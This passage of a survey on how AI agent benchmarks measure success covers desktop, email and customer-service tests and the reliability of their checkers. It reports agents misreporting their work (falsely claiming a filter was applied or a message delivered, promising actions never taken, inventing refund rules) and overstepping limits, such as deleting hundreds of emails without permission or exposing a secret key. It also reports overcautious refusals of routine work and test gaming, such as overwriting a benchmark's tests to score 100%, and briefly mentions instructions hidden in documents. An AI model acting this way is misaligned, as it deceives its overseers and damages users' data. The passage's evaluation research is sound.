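|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
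| Science tasks | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| Science tasks | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Household | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Household | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

In WebShop, nearly all of the improvement remained after the renaming, so the model seems to have learned something about shopping. In the science tasks, the gain fell from 26 points to about 10. In the household tasks, training raised the score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by more than 10 with either set of new names. Someone who saw only the results with the original names would conclude that training had helped in all three.

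Trajectories show part of the reason. In one household task, a trained agent kept issuing "go to" after receiving feedback from the environment that the action was invalid and that it should use "navigate to". Untrained models almost never did this in the same environment.

Gu and colleagues also measured the preference directly by offering agents the old and new names side by side:

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + 1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)} + 1}\right)$$

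This *interface reliance* is the average, over $K$ tasks, of how many times more often the agent uses the old names than the new ones. A value of 1 means no preference. In AgentBench's household environment, it was 15.5 for AgentLM-13B and 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In WebShop, it was 1.00 for AgentLM-13B, even though AgentLM models did very badly there once the old names were gone. A model may use both old and new names when it sees them together and still fail when the old ones are removed, so a value near 1 is not good evidence that renaming is safe.

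The symbols may also make some tasks inherently harder. GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols but only to 34.2 with synonyms, even though Gu and colleagues count it among the models without trajectory training. The synonym results are therefore better evidence that trained agents depend on particular words.

### Checking a whole desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a complete Ubuntu desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the Thunderbird mail client. The agent sees a screenshot, a text outline of the screen or both, and acts by moving the mouse and typing. The benchmark has 369 tasks, and the 2024 experiments limited each attempt to 15 steps.

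Before each attempt, software restores a saved copy of a virtual machine, adds files and opens programs, so the agent often starts partway through a piece of work. Afterwards, a *getter* function collects evidence from the machine, and an *evaluator* function judges it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches Chrome's cookie data and the evaluator checks whether any belong to Amazon. If the right answer changes over time, as a paper's citation count does, the getter looks up the current value when the attempt ends. The tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions.

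Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that the program does not have. An agent succeeds on these by declaring that the task cannot be done. An agent that immediately declared every task impossible would therefore succeed on 8.1% of all tasks, very quickly and at very little cost. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and input, of which 21 did worse than that and the best succeeded on 12.24%.

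The human reference score is 72.36%. It comes from computer-science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. They took a median of 112 seconds per task.

In July 2025, the group that maintains the benchmark released OSWorld-Verified, an updated version. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, it fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty. Agents now score well above the human reference on this version. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists reported scores of 78.7% to 86.1% for recent models from four developers. The top score is 90.2% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026.

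This comparison does not show that agents outperform experienced office workers, because the students were new to the software. The students also attempted the tasks before the 2025 repairs, and agents are now allowed up to 100 steps, compared with 15 in 2024. Agents' scores may also have little room left to improve, because Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld, judged that about 10% of its tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid.

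When the best agent completed 12% of tasks, its speed hardly mattered because most of its work was useless. At 86% or 90%, differences in cost and speed matter much more. Suppose one agent succeeds 86% of the time, and a second succeeds 90% of the time but costs three times as much per attempt. The second agent costs about 2.9 times as much per success, so its higher success rate offsets very little of the extra cost. It could still be the better choice if failures are expensive, because it fails about 29% less often. Time can differ just as widely. Aggarwal and colleagues found two agents with matching OSWorld scores, one of which took 4.4 times as long per task.

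### Tasks that take people an hour or more

XLANG Lab and its collaborators responded to the high scores with a harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. The paper reports that agents average more than 250 steps per attempt, up from about 30.

One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a guide, find receipts in a mailbox, match them with bank charges and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive during the attempt and change what the claim should contain. In some tasks, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

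The checker tests the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can reach in any order. Most checks are programs that inspect files and databases, and a language model's judgments contribute about 12% of the total score. Each agent receives a partial score and a stricter success rate, which Epoch AI explains counts a task only if every checkpoint passes.

The table gives selected results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. Some agents could make several tool calls in one step, and others could make only one.

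| Agent | Calls allowed per step | Success rate | Partial score | Steps per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
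| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | 253 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | 327 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but only about 20% here. The length of the tasks seems to be part of the reason. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The leading agents differ less in their partial scores than in their success rates. With several calls per step, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both satisfy about half of the checkpoints, but Opus's success rate is 5.2 points higher. That gap could still be due to chance, since the margin of error at these rates is about ±7 points on 108 tasks.

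Steps and tool calls can move in opposite directions. When Claude Opus 4.7 could make several calls at once, its steps fell by half and its tool calls nearly doubled, but its partial score hardly changed.

Checking only the final state can also miss harm an agent causes along the way, so *OSWorld 2.0* includes separate safety checks for some tasks. In one attempt, an agent noticed that only 398 MB of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. In another, an agent uploaded a project as instructed but exposed a secret access key in one of its files.

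The June scores are already out of date. In July, a harness called *StateAct* raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 20.6% to 26.9%, mainly by letting it work with files and program data before looking at the screen. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached a partial score of 76.9% on 52 selected tasks in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. This score can't be compared directly with the 54.8% in the table because the tasks and the harness differ.

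## Why do email agents make valid tool calls and still fail the task?

An email agent can fail a task without any tool call returning an error, by moving the wrong message or by making correct calls but stopping halfway through the job. Rejected requests seldom cause email agents to fail. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the most successful agent passed only 33.5% of its tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error.

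These mistakes are easy to make in a mailbox because its records refer to one another. To arrange a meeting from an email thread, an agent has to find the thread, match the names in it to contacts, check when those people are free and create an event. Each later step uses identifiers from earlier ones. If the agent picks the wrong contact, the calendar will still create the event without an error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) calls this an argument error, as opposed to choosing the wrong tool. It also cites earlier work in which capable models kept passing on out-of-date values as chains of calls grew longer.

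Some mailbox actions are also hard to undo. An agent can move a misfiled message back, but it can't unsend an email. The inbox experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) used a deletion tool with no approval step, so the only safeguard was the user's instruction to wait for permission. Such an instruction is a weak safeguard on a long job. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an agent lost its safety instructions when software compressed the conversation, and then deleted hundreds of emails.

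Several other test suites combine email with calendars, documents or customer records. They check success in different ways:

- *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent's files with a reference, exactly or loosely, or runs a short program, for example to confirm that a new meeting clashes with nothing in either person's calendar.
- *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compares the final contents of five databases with the one correct outcome for the task.
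- AppWorld runs hand-written tests on the final database of nine simulated apps, including Gmail, according to the description in *ProST* (2025).
- ClawsBench compares the databases before and after the run, and gives a negative score for irreversible harm.

WorkBench also separately counts *side effects*, which are unwanted changes to the databases. If an agent should have emailed a colleague, doing nothing counts only as a failure, while emailing the wrong colleague also counts as a side effect.

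### How EmailBench scores a task

EmailBench's mailbox belongs to a fictionalised Vince Kaminski, the head of research at the energy company Enron, and is set on a Monday morning in October 2001. It holds 65 invented messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. People who send Kaminski email also appear in his contacts and meetings, and two of the meetings overlap to test whether agents notice the clash.

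The 206 tasks carry 258 checks that a program can run. Of these, 123 look for certain text in the agent's final answer, 101 test some condition in the mailbox, 32 confirm that something exists, and only two inspect a sent message. There are also 211 written rubrics, which an LLM judge scores from 0 to 1. The judge sees the request, the answer and a shortened record of the tool calls. When a task has both kinds of check, each kind supplies half the score:

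$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}s_{\text{static}} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_{\text{LLM}}$$

Here $s_{\text{static}}$ is the average result of the program checks, and $s_{\text{LLM}}$ is the average rubric score. The 43 tasks without program checks use the rubric score alone. To pass, an agent must score at least 0.5 and meet every check the task's author marked as critical.

One task shows why the second condition matters. The agent must create three folders and move mail from automated senders into Automated, high-importance mail into Action Required and the remaining unread mail into FYI Only, without changing sent mail. The order matters because two of the automated messages are also high-importance and belong in Automated.

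Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all six program checks on this task but didn't finish it. The checks confirmed that the folders existed, that at least four messages from each of two lists had moved, and that no sent mail had moved, but they didn't test which folder the messages went into. The judge gave the attempt 0 on the rubric, so its score was $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.50$. That is just enough to pass, and the attempt failed only because the rubric was critical, so a 0 on it failed the whole attempt.

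### Ten calls that worked and 29 that didn't

Sonnet was also the agent in the ten-call run mentioned earlier, which sorted mail into project folders and passed. The agent used the new Projects folder's identifier to put three subfolders inside it. It then searched for each project's name, moved the matching messages in three batches, and reported what it had done.

On the triage task, the agent made 29 calls and used all 15 rounds, taking 89 seconds instead of 35. In the first seven rounds, it created three folders, then moved seven automated messages and six high-importance ones. It then went back to listing messages, created the same three folders again in round 12, and was still listing messages when the rounds ran out. Its final answer was "Let me continue getting all inbox messages:".

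The extra calls didn't help, but EmailBench may have partly caused them. It records each change in a log but still lists messages from the original mailbox, so moved messages still appear in the inbox. An agent that rechecks the inbox sees mail it has already filed, which may be why this one started over. The agent never needed to recheck the inbox on the project-folder task.

### What call success leaves out

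The table gives the results for all eight configurations. A call counts as successful if the mailbox returns no error, even if it was the wrong call.

| Configuration | Tasks passed | Calls without an error | Calls per task | Time per task | Failures with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 99.7% | 5.68 | 27.1 s | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.6% | 99.7% | 5.37 | 40.6 s | 4 |
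| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 28.2% | 96.8% | 3.61 | 21.8 s | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 27.7% | 94.1% | 8.65 | 31.7 s | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7% | 95.4% | 2.66 | 17.8 s | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.8% | 92.4% | 1.86 | 15.8 s | 71 |
| o3 | 22.3% | 95.8% | 6.51 | 67.2 s | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9% | 92.1% | 1.83 | 13.6 s | 71 |

Sonnet had errors in only four of its 1,170 calls, so at least 133 of its 137 failed tasks involved no failed call at all. Errors were more of a problem for GPT-5.5. It had 106 failed calls, and when another call followed, that one succeeded only 14% of the time. (Some of these were in the same round, before the agent could see the error.)

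Singh and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, give examples from newer models, and in these the mistake lies in how the agent used the information it had:

- Many of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results. When five calendar events come back, a model may assume there are no others and answer from an incomplete list.
- A user asks for a meeting with Dmitri if he has overdue tasks. He has two unfinished tasks due that day but none overdue, and the model books the meeting anyway.
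- A task depends on whether one percentage change is larger than another. Claude Opus 4.8 compared a percentage with a raw number instead.

In ClawsBench, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes got a "channel not found" error when trying to post a message in the chat program Slack. They sent the message to Slack's built-in bot instead and reported that the intended recipient had received it. A count of tool-call errors would show one failed call followed by a successful recovery.

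*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on ServiceNow, a platform for running company services. Tool errors were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones, so the agents seem to have recovered from most errors.

Bad calls matter much more when an agent doesn't know its tools. Li and colleagues first ran six models on ClawsBench without instructions for the mail, calendar and other services. The agents made more than a thousand errors by calling commands that didn't exist, and succeeded on 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. With the instructions and a page of general rules, they succeeded on 39% to 63%. EmailBench gives the agent a formal description of every tool from the start, which probably prevents many of these errors.

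### Failing without trying

GPT-5 has the fewest calls and the shortest time in the EmailBench table, partly because it made no tool call in 71 of its failed attempts. Failures without tool calls also lower GPT-5.2's figures. When GPT-5 made at least one call, it averaged 2.8, compared with Sonnet's 5.9. Its successful attempts averaged 3.0 calls and its failures 1.5. GPT-5 may still be more efficient than Sonnet when it uses tools, although the tasks it passed may also have been easier.

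Singh and colleagues also tried Phi-4 and Mistral Large, which never called a tool and passed nothing. Both would rank first in any comparison that rewards fewer calls. Dividing the pass rate by the average time has a milder version of the same problem, and would rank GPT-5 above Sonnet (1.54 percentage points per second against 1.24).

In an attempt without tool calls, the agent may have refused, made up an answer, or correctly explained that it lacked the tools. At most 25 EmailBench tasks needed tools that the agents didn't have, so missing tools can explain only about a third of GPT-5's 71 cases. Someone would have to read the other answers to find out what happened. Doing nothing can also be correct. In the original WorkBench, 18% of tasks required no change to the databases, for example because there were no meetings to cancel on the given date, so an agent that did nothing would have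 passed them.

*ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, found the same behaviour in GPT-5.4-mini. It averaged 3.6 calls per conversation, the fewest of nine agents, and ranked first for efficiency. The other agents answered 1.1% to 9.2% of opening requests without looking anything up or changing anything. GPT-5.4-mini did so for 28.3%, and succeeded on only 44.3% of those requests. Its overall success rate was 56.3%, compared with 69.6% for the best agent, which averaged 7.2 calls.

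Inactivity can also make an agent look safe. Without instructions for the services, Claude Opus 4.6 took no unsafe actions in ClawsBench's safety tasks, but it didn't complete any of them. With instructions, it completed 50% safely and did something harmful in 23%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of harm with instructions, at 7%, partly because it refused to act in 39 attempts after misreading a routine warning about authentication. Li and colleagues therefore report both the share of tasks completed safely and the share with unsafe actions, to distinguish careful agents from those that can't do the work.

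Agents also fail by carrying on too long. The o3 configuration used all 15 rounds in 44 of its 206 EmailBench attempts. In the ServiceNow tests, failed tasks were more common than successful ones both near zero calls and above 30, so the average number of calls could hide two different problems.

### Tasks that cross several apps

Success tends to fall when a task involves more kinds of record. Singh and colleagues label each task with the domains it needs, such as messages, calendar or contacts, and report pass rates for four configurations:

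| Domains in the task | Number of tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.4, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 37.7% | 33.6% | 34.4% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 53 | 34.0% | 28.3% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row is weak evidence, since its 14.3% is one success in seven tasks. But other suites show a similar decline. In OfficeBench, GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, passed 64.5% of tasks that used one app, 60.0% with two and 21.4% with three. The success rate of two graduate students on the same tasks fell only from 96% to 88%. In ClawsBench, success was 23 percentage points lower on tasks that used more than one service, and harmful actions were about 10 points more common.

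None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding an app, because tasks that use more apps usually also have more steps. The kind of work also matters. Sonnet passed eight of EmailBench's nine folder tasks but only two of the 12 that involved changing the calendar.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

Errors in EmailBench cause some of the failures. One task asks for the percentage of each sender's emails that are unread. A critical check is meant to pass any answer that contains a percentage, but the software searches for the search pattern's literal text, which no normal answer would contain. Sonnet failed this check with an answer that included "100.0%", although the judge also found its figures wrong. The calendar software drops fractions of an hour, which leaves four events with no duration, while some rubrics still use the original times. This may explain part of the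 poor calendar results.

Other tasks don't match the setup. Nineteen involve project boards, for which the agents had no tools, and six need directory or contact-group tools, which were also missing. Another 30 name a different user, although every attempt used Kaminski's mailbox. One task falls into two of these groups, so there are 54 in all. Singh and colleagues recalculated the results without them, and every configuration scored lower. Sonnet fell from 33.5% to 28.3%, because it had passed 48.1% of the removed tasks. One possible reason is lenient grading: the LLM judge alone decides the result for 43% of the removed tasks, compared with 13% of the rest. Singh and colleagues haven't compared the judge's scores with those of human experts.

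Each configuration also attempted each task only once. With 206 tasks, the margin of error on Sonnet's pass rate is about ±6 points, so its lead over Opus could be due to chance. The model names are also uncertain, because requests labelled "o3" went to an internal service named for GPT-5 with reasoning.

Benchmark faults like these can change scores substantially. When Styles and Miller repaired WorkBench, GPT-4's success rate rose from 49% to 57% with no change to the model. In one group of ten tasks, the prompt had shown line breaks as typed symbols, and an agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten.

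### Newer results

The EmailBench attempts date from early May 2026, and the two leading configurations used models from 2025. A month later, Styles and Miller ran 24 models on the repaired WorkBench. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the 690 tasks and caused harmful side effects in 1.9%. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43%, with side effects in 26%.

Newer models explain only part of the difference between the two benchmarks. GPT-5 completes 84.3% of WorkBench tasks but passes 20.9% in EmailBench, although the service labeled GPT-5 in EmailBench has "chat" in its name, so the two tests may have used different versions. WorkBench's tasks are also more uniform. They consist of ten variations on each of 69 templates, and each task has a single correct final state. EmailBench also asks for documents such as meeting briefs, which have no single correct form. WorkBench's tasks and answers have been public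 since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and Styles and Miller therefore treat the improvement over time as an upper bound.

Results from the two suites that measure harm separately also differ on whether more successful agents are safer. On WorkBench, the models that complete the most tasks generally cause the fewest side effects. Li and colleagues found no such pattern in ClawsBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in the common harness and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions. This is probably partly because most harm in WorkBench comes from mistakes, which become rarer as models improve. ClawsBench's safety tasks are designed to prompt unsafe actions, for example with instructions hidden in a document or a request to share confidential files, and an agent can do harm by following these competently.

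Agents still struggle with messier workspaces. In November 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks with short requests and workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that agents built on the leading models fail to complete about four in ten of these tasks.

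## Can a recorded pass be trusted?

Every success rate depends on a checker's verdicts, and some of those verdicts are wrong. For example, one of EmailBench's checks rejects every normal answer. A correct verdict can also mislead, because an agent may break a rule while reaching the right end state, or pass a task once and fail it on the next attempt.

### Checkers against experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measures how often automatic grading goes wrong. The researchers collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, using tasks from five web benchmarks, including WebArena. An expert on web agents reviewed each trajectory and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. The researchers compared the experts' verdicts on success with those of the benchmarks' own rule-based checks and 12 LLM judges.

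A checker's *precision* is the share of its recorded passes that the experts also counted as successes. Its *recall* is the share of the experts' successes that it recorded as passes. The rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. At those rates, if agents really succeeded 100 times, the checks would record about 67 passes, 11 of them wrong. Recall is low partly because the checks can reject a correct answer over its wording. For example, when a user asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, an agent may answer in a full sentence that names Acadia National Park and fail because the check accepts only the name.

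The LLM judges passed too many failed runs. The most precise judge, GPT-4o given a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For every 100 real successes, it would record about 119 passes, 36 of them wrong.

The table shows the success rates that each method gave to the same WebArena attempts.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
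| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both automatic methods rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. Random variation between runs can't explain the reversal, because the experts and both automatic methods graded the same runs. The size of the error also depends on the agent, since the rules understate Claude's success rate by 44% and Qwen's by 11%.

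The judges tended to believe what agents wrote about themselves. In one attempt, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed to have applied it, and the judge agreed. Giving a judge more information didn't necessarily help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot alone and 62.1% with a text outline as well. It was close to useless for spotting side effects, because the experts agreed with only about 7% of its reports of them.

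These judges are models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably better. The experts' labels also have limits, since two experts who reviewed the same agent's WebArena attempts agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

### Passing without doing the work

Another way to test a checker is to give it an agent with no ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this as part of a wider review, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They set two conditions for a trustworthy result. Under *outcome validity*, the checker accepts an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Under *task validity*, an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had faults in outcome validity and seven had faults in task validity.

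Their clearest case is τ-bench, the customer-service test covering an airline and an online shop, each with a written policy. A program compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for certain text. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay as it was. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. An agent that prints the whole database passes 40%, because its output also contains the text that some checks look for. On the shop tasks, the agent that does nothing passes 6% and the one that prints the database passes 9.6%.

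The checker's verdict on the idle agent is arguably correct, since the database is in the right state. But the pass doesn't show that the agent looked up the ticket or understood the rules. Zhu and colleagues found more direct faults elsewhere:

- SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could overwrite the files without the password, and so score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
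- KernelBench tests code for graphics chips. It varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory, and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.
- CVE-Bench asks agents to attack vulnerable websites. For one type of attack, it looked for the word "SLEEP" in a database log, whether or not the command had run. This raised success rates by 32.5 points.
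- In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the checks depended on live websites that had since changed. An agent could do these tasks correctly and still fail.

Developers have since repaired several of these tests. Zhu and colleagues corrected CVE-Bench themselves, and OSWorld-Verified came out the same month. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard site, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and a cleaned set keeps the other 26. According to the cleaned set's companion page, some of the original answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-bench, which includes corrections to the older tasks.

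Repairs can also show that a task was easier than it seemed. In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, changed 28 tasks. The instructions for one task asked for a different dialect of the database language SQL than its tests expected. After the repairs, agents passed several tasks that none had passed before, and every task had been passed by at least one agent.

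Even with better answer keys, an agent can still get credit for doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a trivial agent's score next to the real agents' scores, which only one of the ten benchmarks they examined had done. A harness can also cause false passes. In December 2025, the maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed an agent whose harness contained examples from the test set.

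### Right result, wrong procedure

Suppose an airline agent cancels the right booking but invents a refund rule while talking to the customer. The database is correct, so the agent passes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a *corrupt success*. They count a pass as clean only if the attempt also meets six criteria:

- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions follow the rules.
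- *Policy faithfulness*: what it tells the customer about the rules is true.
- *Execution consistency*: it did what it claims to have done.
- *Data faithfulness*: the prices, dates and other details it gives match what its tools returned.
- *Intent adherence*: it respects the customer's stated wishes.
- *Question fulfilment*: it answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Each criterion is worth 1 if the attempt meets it throughout and 0 otherwise, and the stricter score is a product:

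$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

Here $U$ is the ordinary pass or fail, and the other terms are the six criteria in the order above. A single violation turns a pass into a 0.

Cao and colleagues ran three agents on τ-bench, with four attempts per task, and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts.

| Agent | Domain | Success rate | Clean success rate | Share of passes that were corrupt |
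|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral's ordinary success rate is 7 points higher than Kimi's, but its clean success rate is 11 points lower. The agents also violate different criteria. In the airline tests, Mistral often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, while 78% of Kimi's violations involved misstating or breaking the policy. GPT-5 sometimes told a customer it would do something and then never made the tool call. Such an attempt can still pass if the task required no change to the database. Occasionally the simulated customer caused the failure by confirming an action and ending the conversation in the same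 message, which left the agent no chance to act.

The researchers read all 131 airline passes that the judge had marked as corrupt and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them. This is good evidence that the marked passes were flawed, but it doesn't show how many flawed passes the judge missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so if it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes, its 27% is too low.

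A stronger objection is that the criteria treat all violations alike. A loosely worded statement about a refund rule voids a pass just as an unauthorised cancellation does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Without that weighting, the figures show how often agents depart from correct procedure but give little indication of how much harm this would cause a real airline.

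### Invalid calls on the way to a pass

A recorded pass can also include tool calls that could not run. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replays an agent's calls in order and finds the first invalid one. A call is valid if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any identifier it uses is available and the environment accepts the action. A program checks this without an LLM judge and accepts any workable sequence of calls.

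The *trajectory executability rate* is the share of attempts in which every call is valid. A second measure gives credit for getting further before the first error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i - 1}{T_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of calls in attempt $i$, and $d_i$ is the position of the first invalid call, or $T_i + 1$ if there is none. An attempt whose third call out of five is invalid scores $2/5$, even if the agent recovers and completes the task.

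In one experiment, an agent built on GPT-5.4 wrote a plan and followed it without checking it. On 200 tasks from BFCL, a test of multi-step tool use, it succeeded 94% of the time, but only 47% of its attempts had no invalid calls, so at least half of its successes included one. When another model call checked the plan before the agent acted, the share of fully valid attempts rose to 94%. On ToolSandbox, the agent with the unchecked plan had the highest success rate of the four GPT-5.4 versions, at 69%, but only 48% of its attempts were fully valid.

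When the environment refuses a request, the agent may lose only a moment, and the agents in the ServiceNow tests recovered from most errors. Mistakes in actions that change the environment's state are more serious. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed τ-bench trajectories and found that each additional deviation in such an action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. The executability rate counts a refused lookup the same as a refused payment. It can also miss corrupt successes, because an agent may break a written rule with a call that the software accepts.

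### Passing every time

An agent that passes a task today may fail it tomorrow. For this, τ-bench introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. Testers estimate it by running each task $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \binom{c_i}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $c_i$ is the number of successful attempts at task $i$. The ratio is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes.

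If an agent has an 80% chance of passing a certain task, its chance of passing eight times in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. A tester who doesn't know the 80% might run the task ten times to estimate the chance of eight straight passes. Eight passes in the ten runs would give an estimate of 2%, nine would give 20%, and ten would give 100%. Over many such ten-run tests the estimates would average 17%, but any one of them can be far off, so a reliable figure needs many tasks or many attempts.

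Tasks of mixed difficulty behave differently, as in GPT-4's τ-bench results described earlier. Take two agents that each succeed on 80% of attempts. The first has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 17%. The second always passes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so its pass^8 is 80%. In general, if $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate,

$$\bar{p}^{\,k} \le \text{pass}^k \le \bar{p}$$

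Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists Qwen3.8 Max as the leader on τ³-bench's banking tasks, with 51.3%. That score is consistent with a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%.

Cao and colleagues do report pass^4, the share of tasks an agent passes on all four attempts. On the shop tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of attempts and had a pass^4 of 58%, well above the 39% expected if all tasks were equally difficult. It never passed 8% of the tasks and passed the other 34% only some of the time. If each pass must also meet the six criteria, its pass^4 falls to 24%.

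GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but newer tests still show that agents with higher success rates aren't always more consistent. *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of the Princeton site, scores how alike an agent's repeated runs are, so an agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time. The most consistent agent succeeds 83.1% of the time and scores 0.77 for consistency of outcome. Another agent succeeds only 32.1% of the time but scores 0.69, higher than the 0.65 scored by an agent that succeeds 80.8% of the time.

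For the same reason, an agent that does nothing has a pass^k of 38% on the original airline tasks, however large $k$ is. In Cao and colleagues' airline tests, Kimi's pass^4 was 28% and Mistral's was 18%. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the simulated customer, which is a language model and can phrase the same request differently each time.

How much pass^k matters depends on how the agent is used. A company that handles 1,000 different requests at an 80% success rate has about 200 failures, whatever its pass^8. But if only certain kinds of request fail, the company can send those to its staff, which it can't do if any request might fail.

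### Would better checkers be enough?

Better checkers would help. The Terminal-Bench repairs changed which tasks counted as solved, and a checker that reads the transcript can catch an invented refund rule. But cost, length and time would still need to be measured, because even a perfect verdict on the outcome leaves them out. In Cao and colleagues' shop tests, GPT-5 took an average of 124 seconds per task, about four times as long as Kimi's 29. The six criteria lowered both agents' success rates, but neither the old rates nor the new ones show this difference in time.

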